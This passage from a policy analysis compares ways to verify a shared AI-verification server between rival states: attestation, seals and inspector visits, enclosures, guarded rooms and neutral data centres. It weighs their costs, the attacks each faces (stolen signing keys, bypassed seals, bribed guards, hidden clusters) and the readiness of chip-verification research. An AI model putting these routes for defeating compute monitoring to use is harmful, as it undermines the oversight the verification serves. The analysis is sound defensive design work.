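| Arrangement | Capital cost | Yearly staff | Delay to deploy | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation alone | $0.6 million | 1 or 2 | Weeks | 1–3% on new GPUs; up to 40% if badly configured |
| Attestation with seals and monthly visits | About $10 million | 2 or 3 | Months | The same, plus pauses for visits |
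| Tamper-responsive enclosure | About $20 million | 2 or 3 | Two years or more | The same, plus pauses after false alarms |
| Jointly guarded room | About $20 million | About 22 | Months for a basic room; two years or more with enclosures | Guards add none |
| Neutral data centre | Perhaps $120 million | 30 or more | Years | None from the site, but records have to travel |

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | What a state attacker must do | How failure shows |
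|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation alone | Software hash, chip identity, firmware version | Steal a signing key, or get the manufacturer to certify a false one | Probably not at all |
| Attestation with seals and monthly visits | Also the address, one room and a few staff | Get past the seals between visits, then copy the key | A damaged seal at the next visit, if inspectors notice it |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | The same, plus sensor readings | Reach the key before the sensors erase it | The machine stops signing answers |
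| Jointly guarded room | Also daily routines and deliveries | Bribe or overpower the other party's guards | An alarm within minutes, unless the guards are bribed |
| Neutral data centre | Little of the developer's own site, but the records leave the country | Corrupt the centre's equipment or staff, or seize the building | Seizure is obvious; hidden tampering may not be |

The first row covers only the cost of the two servers. The second adds the rest of the batch, the rooms and the attack test, and the third adds the engineering. The guarded room includes an enclosure around the instructor. The figure for the neutral centre is a guess based on Votkinsk, which cost about $120 million to set up in today's money.

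Attestation alone is by far the cheapest option, but a successful attack on it might never be discovered. Monthly visits cost about $0.6 million a year and give the rival a chance of discovering an intrusion. Permanent guards add $3 million a year and cut the rival's detection time from weeks to minutes, which leaves far fewer "compliant" answers in doubt.

The developer may reasonably object to having ten of the rival's guards living nearby. The parties could start with permanent guards and replace them with more frequent visits once the seals and sensors have survived a year of attack tests. This order would be easier to negotiate than adding guards after a scandal.

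### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues studied how states could check the use of thousands of AI chips, drawing on published work and 18 interviews with experts. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record and sign what they do | Gives the clearest view of the computation | Chips are insecure and suppliers may not be trusted |
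| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips so that others can compare it with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other readings show how much computing took place, and trusted computers rerun samples of it | Can be added to existing chips | Needs separate trusted clusters and has unsolved technical problems |
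| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | May need no cooperation | Hard for a third party to confirm |

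They judge that the three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They are not pessimistic about that research, because they could outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified.

The security features in AI chips may face the hardest problems, because the same chip does the work and checks it. Making the checks more secure may slow the chip or delay its release, which its maker has commercial reasons to avoid. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for establishing a chip's identity. Companies that reward outsiders for reporting such flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, and an intelligence service could easily pay more.

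The shared verifier most resembles the trusted computers in the sensor layer. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters and designing tamper-proof server enclosures among the open challenges.

Scher and Thiergart reached similar conclusions in November 2024. They judged the main options as follows:

- *Inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras.* States could start immediately if they agreed to give access.
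- *Limits on the data that can enter or leave a group of chips.* These would make it inefficient for the group to join a large training run. They probably need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access.
- *FlexHEG.* Engineers could probably design and test one version of this secure enclosure for AI chips in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.
- *Model evaluations inside a trusted execution environment.* Basic versions should be available soon, but current chips may not withstand a well-resourced state.
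- *Rerunning work in a data centre that both sides trust.* They call this "a tall order" and say that development has to start early.

They expected most of the methods they studied to need years of research, but they were optimistic because physical access can often replace missing technology. If a chip can't yet prove where it is, for example, an inspector can go and look at it.

Two years later, flexHEG is still mostly a design, so the two-year estimate is best counted from when the work is funded. Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at MIRI. MIRI's plain-language *Summary* repeated the main judgement in March 2026 and warned that a well-resourced attacker could still fake a chip's location.

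Both assessments mainly concern large fleets, where a method has to work thousands of times. The two servers are an easier case, because the parties can inspect them by hand and replace them if a flaw appears.

### The manufacturer's word or the inspector's eyes

Attestation has advantages besides privacy. It can check every server in a fleet before every job, while an inspector checks a few seals a month and gets tired. It also works in places that no state would open to foreigners. Gloria Z also argues that companies would improve the technology for their own reasons, so governments wouldn't have to force them to build something unprofitable. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, already use trusted execution environments to convince customers that nobody can read their AI chats. The customer's software checks the attestation, and an inspector's remote check would be very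 similar.

But all of this depends on the manufacturer's keys, and a government may be able to order the manufacturer to misuse them. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using this technology in AI governance is that the hardware is hard to audit.

Remote attestation is lopsided between the United States and China because it relies on chipmakers' signatures, and Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American. If China used those signatures to check an American developer, it would be trusting companies that the United States could pressure. The United States could trust them more when checking a Chinese developer, although China could still attack the chips physically. If the Chinese developer used chips from Huawei, which has developed its own version of confidential computing, the United States would have the same problem as China. Visits don't have this imbalance, since each country can send people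 it trusts with instruments it built.

Critics of inspections can point to the INF Treaty, where, Krass reports, many analysts thought inspections added only marginally to what satellites and other intelligence already showed. By then, neither side had a military reason to cheat, and the inspections mattered mainly because the Soviet Union was willing to accept them. One analysis he quotes warned that inspections tend to be most useful when the parties want to cooperate and therefore need inspections least.

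That criticism applies less to a shared verifier. Satellites can detect a missile base but not tampering with a server, so visits give the rival information it can't easily get another way. Krass's political point still holds, because a developer that suddenly refuses visits gives the rival a clear warning. A developer that relied on attestation alone could keep sending valid signatures while it cheated.

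The choice therefore depends mostly on who made the chips and who might attack them. Attestation is probably enough between allies who both trust the manufacturer and fear only criminals or careless staff. Rivals need more than attestation, so the developer has to accept some visitors if it wants the other side to believe the verifier's answers.

### Combining the two, and what both miss

Visits can fix one of attestation's main weaknesses by tying a signature to a particular machine. The parties could do this in five steps:

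1. At the joint inspection site, they record the public signing keys of the chips in the servers chosen for use.
2. From then on, the rival accepts signatures only from those chips. A key stolen from some other server is useless.
3. Before each batch of records, attestation confirms that the servers are running the agreed software.
4. At each visit, inspectors check the seals, then send a fresh random number to the cabinet over a short cable. A correct reply shows that the key is in the room, although a copy could also exist elsewhere.
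5. A broken seal puts every answer since the last good visit in doubt, even if the signatures are valid. A failed attestation leads to an early visit, even if the seals look fine.

Attestation and seals are useful against different attacks. Attestation should reveal that the developer has loaded a different program over the network, which would leave the seals intact. It does not reveal that an intruder has opened the server and copied its key, but the seals might.

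Their chances of detection are therefore not independent. Suppose the three seals on the rival's server have a 66 per cent chance of revealing an intrusion, as in the earlier example, and attestation has a 90 per cent chance of revealing a changed program. If these chances were independent, at least one check would reveal the cheating about 97 per cent of the time. But an intruder who gets past the seals can reach the circuit board and copy the key. Attestation then adds nothing, so the chance of detection is only 66 per cent. To make physical attacks harder, the parties have to improve the seals, enclosures or guards.

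Neither jointly held hardware nor remote attestation can reveal a backdoor built into every chip, a mistake in the agreed program, or work that the developer left out of its records, and neither can stop the developer's government from cutting the cable and expelling the inspectors on the same day.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat needs to get past only one part of a large verification system and will choose the part where it is least likely to be caught. Once the two servers are well guarded, a developer that wants to break the rules will probably leave them alone and do the forbidden work on a hidden cluster. Another $3 million a year would then be better spent on finding such clusters, through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblower protection, than on a second team of guards.
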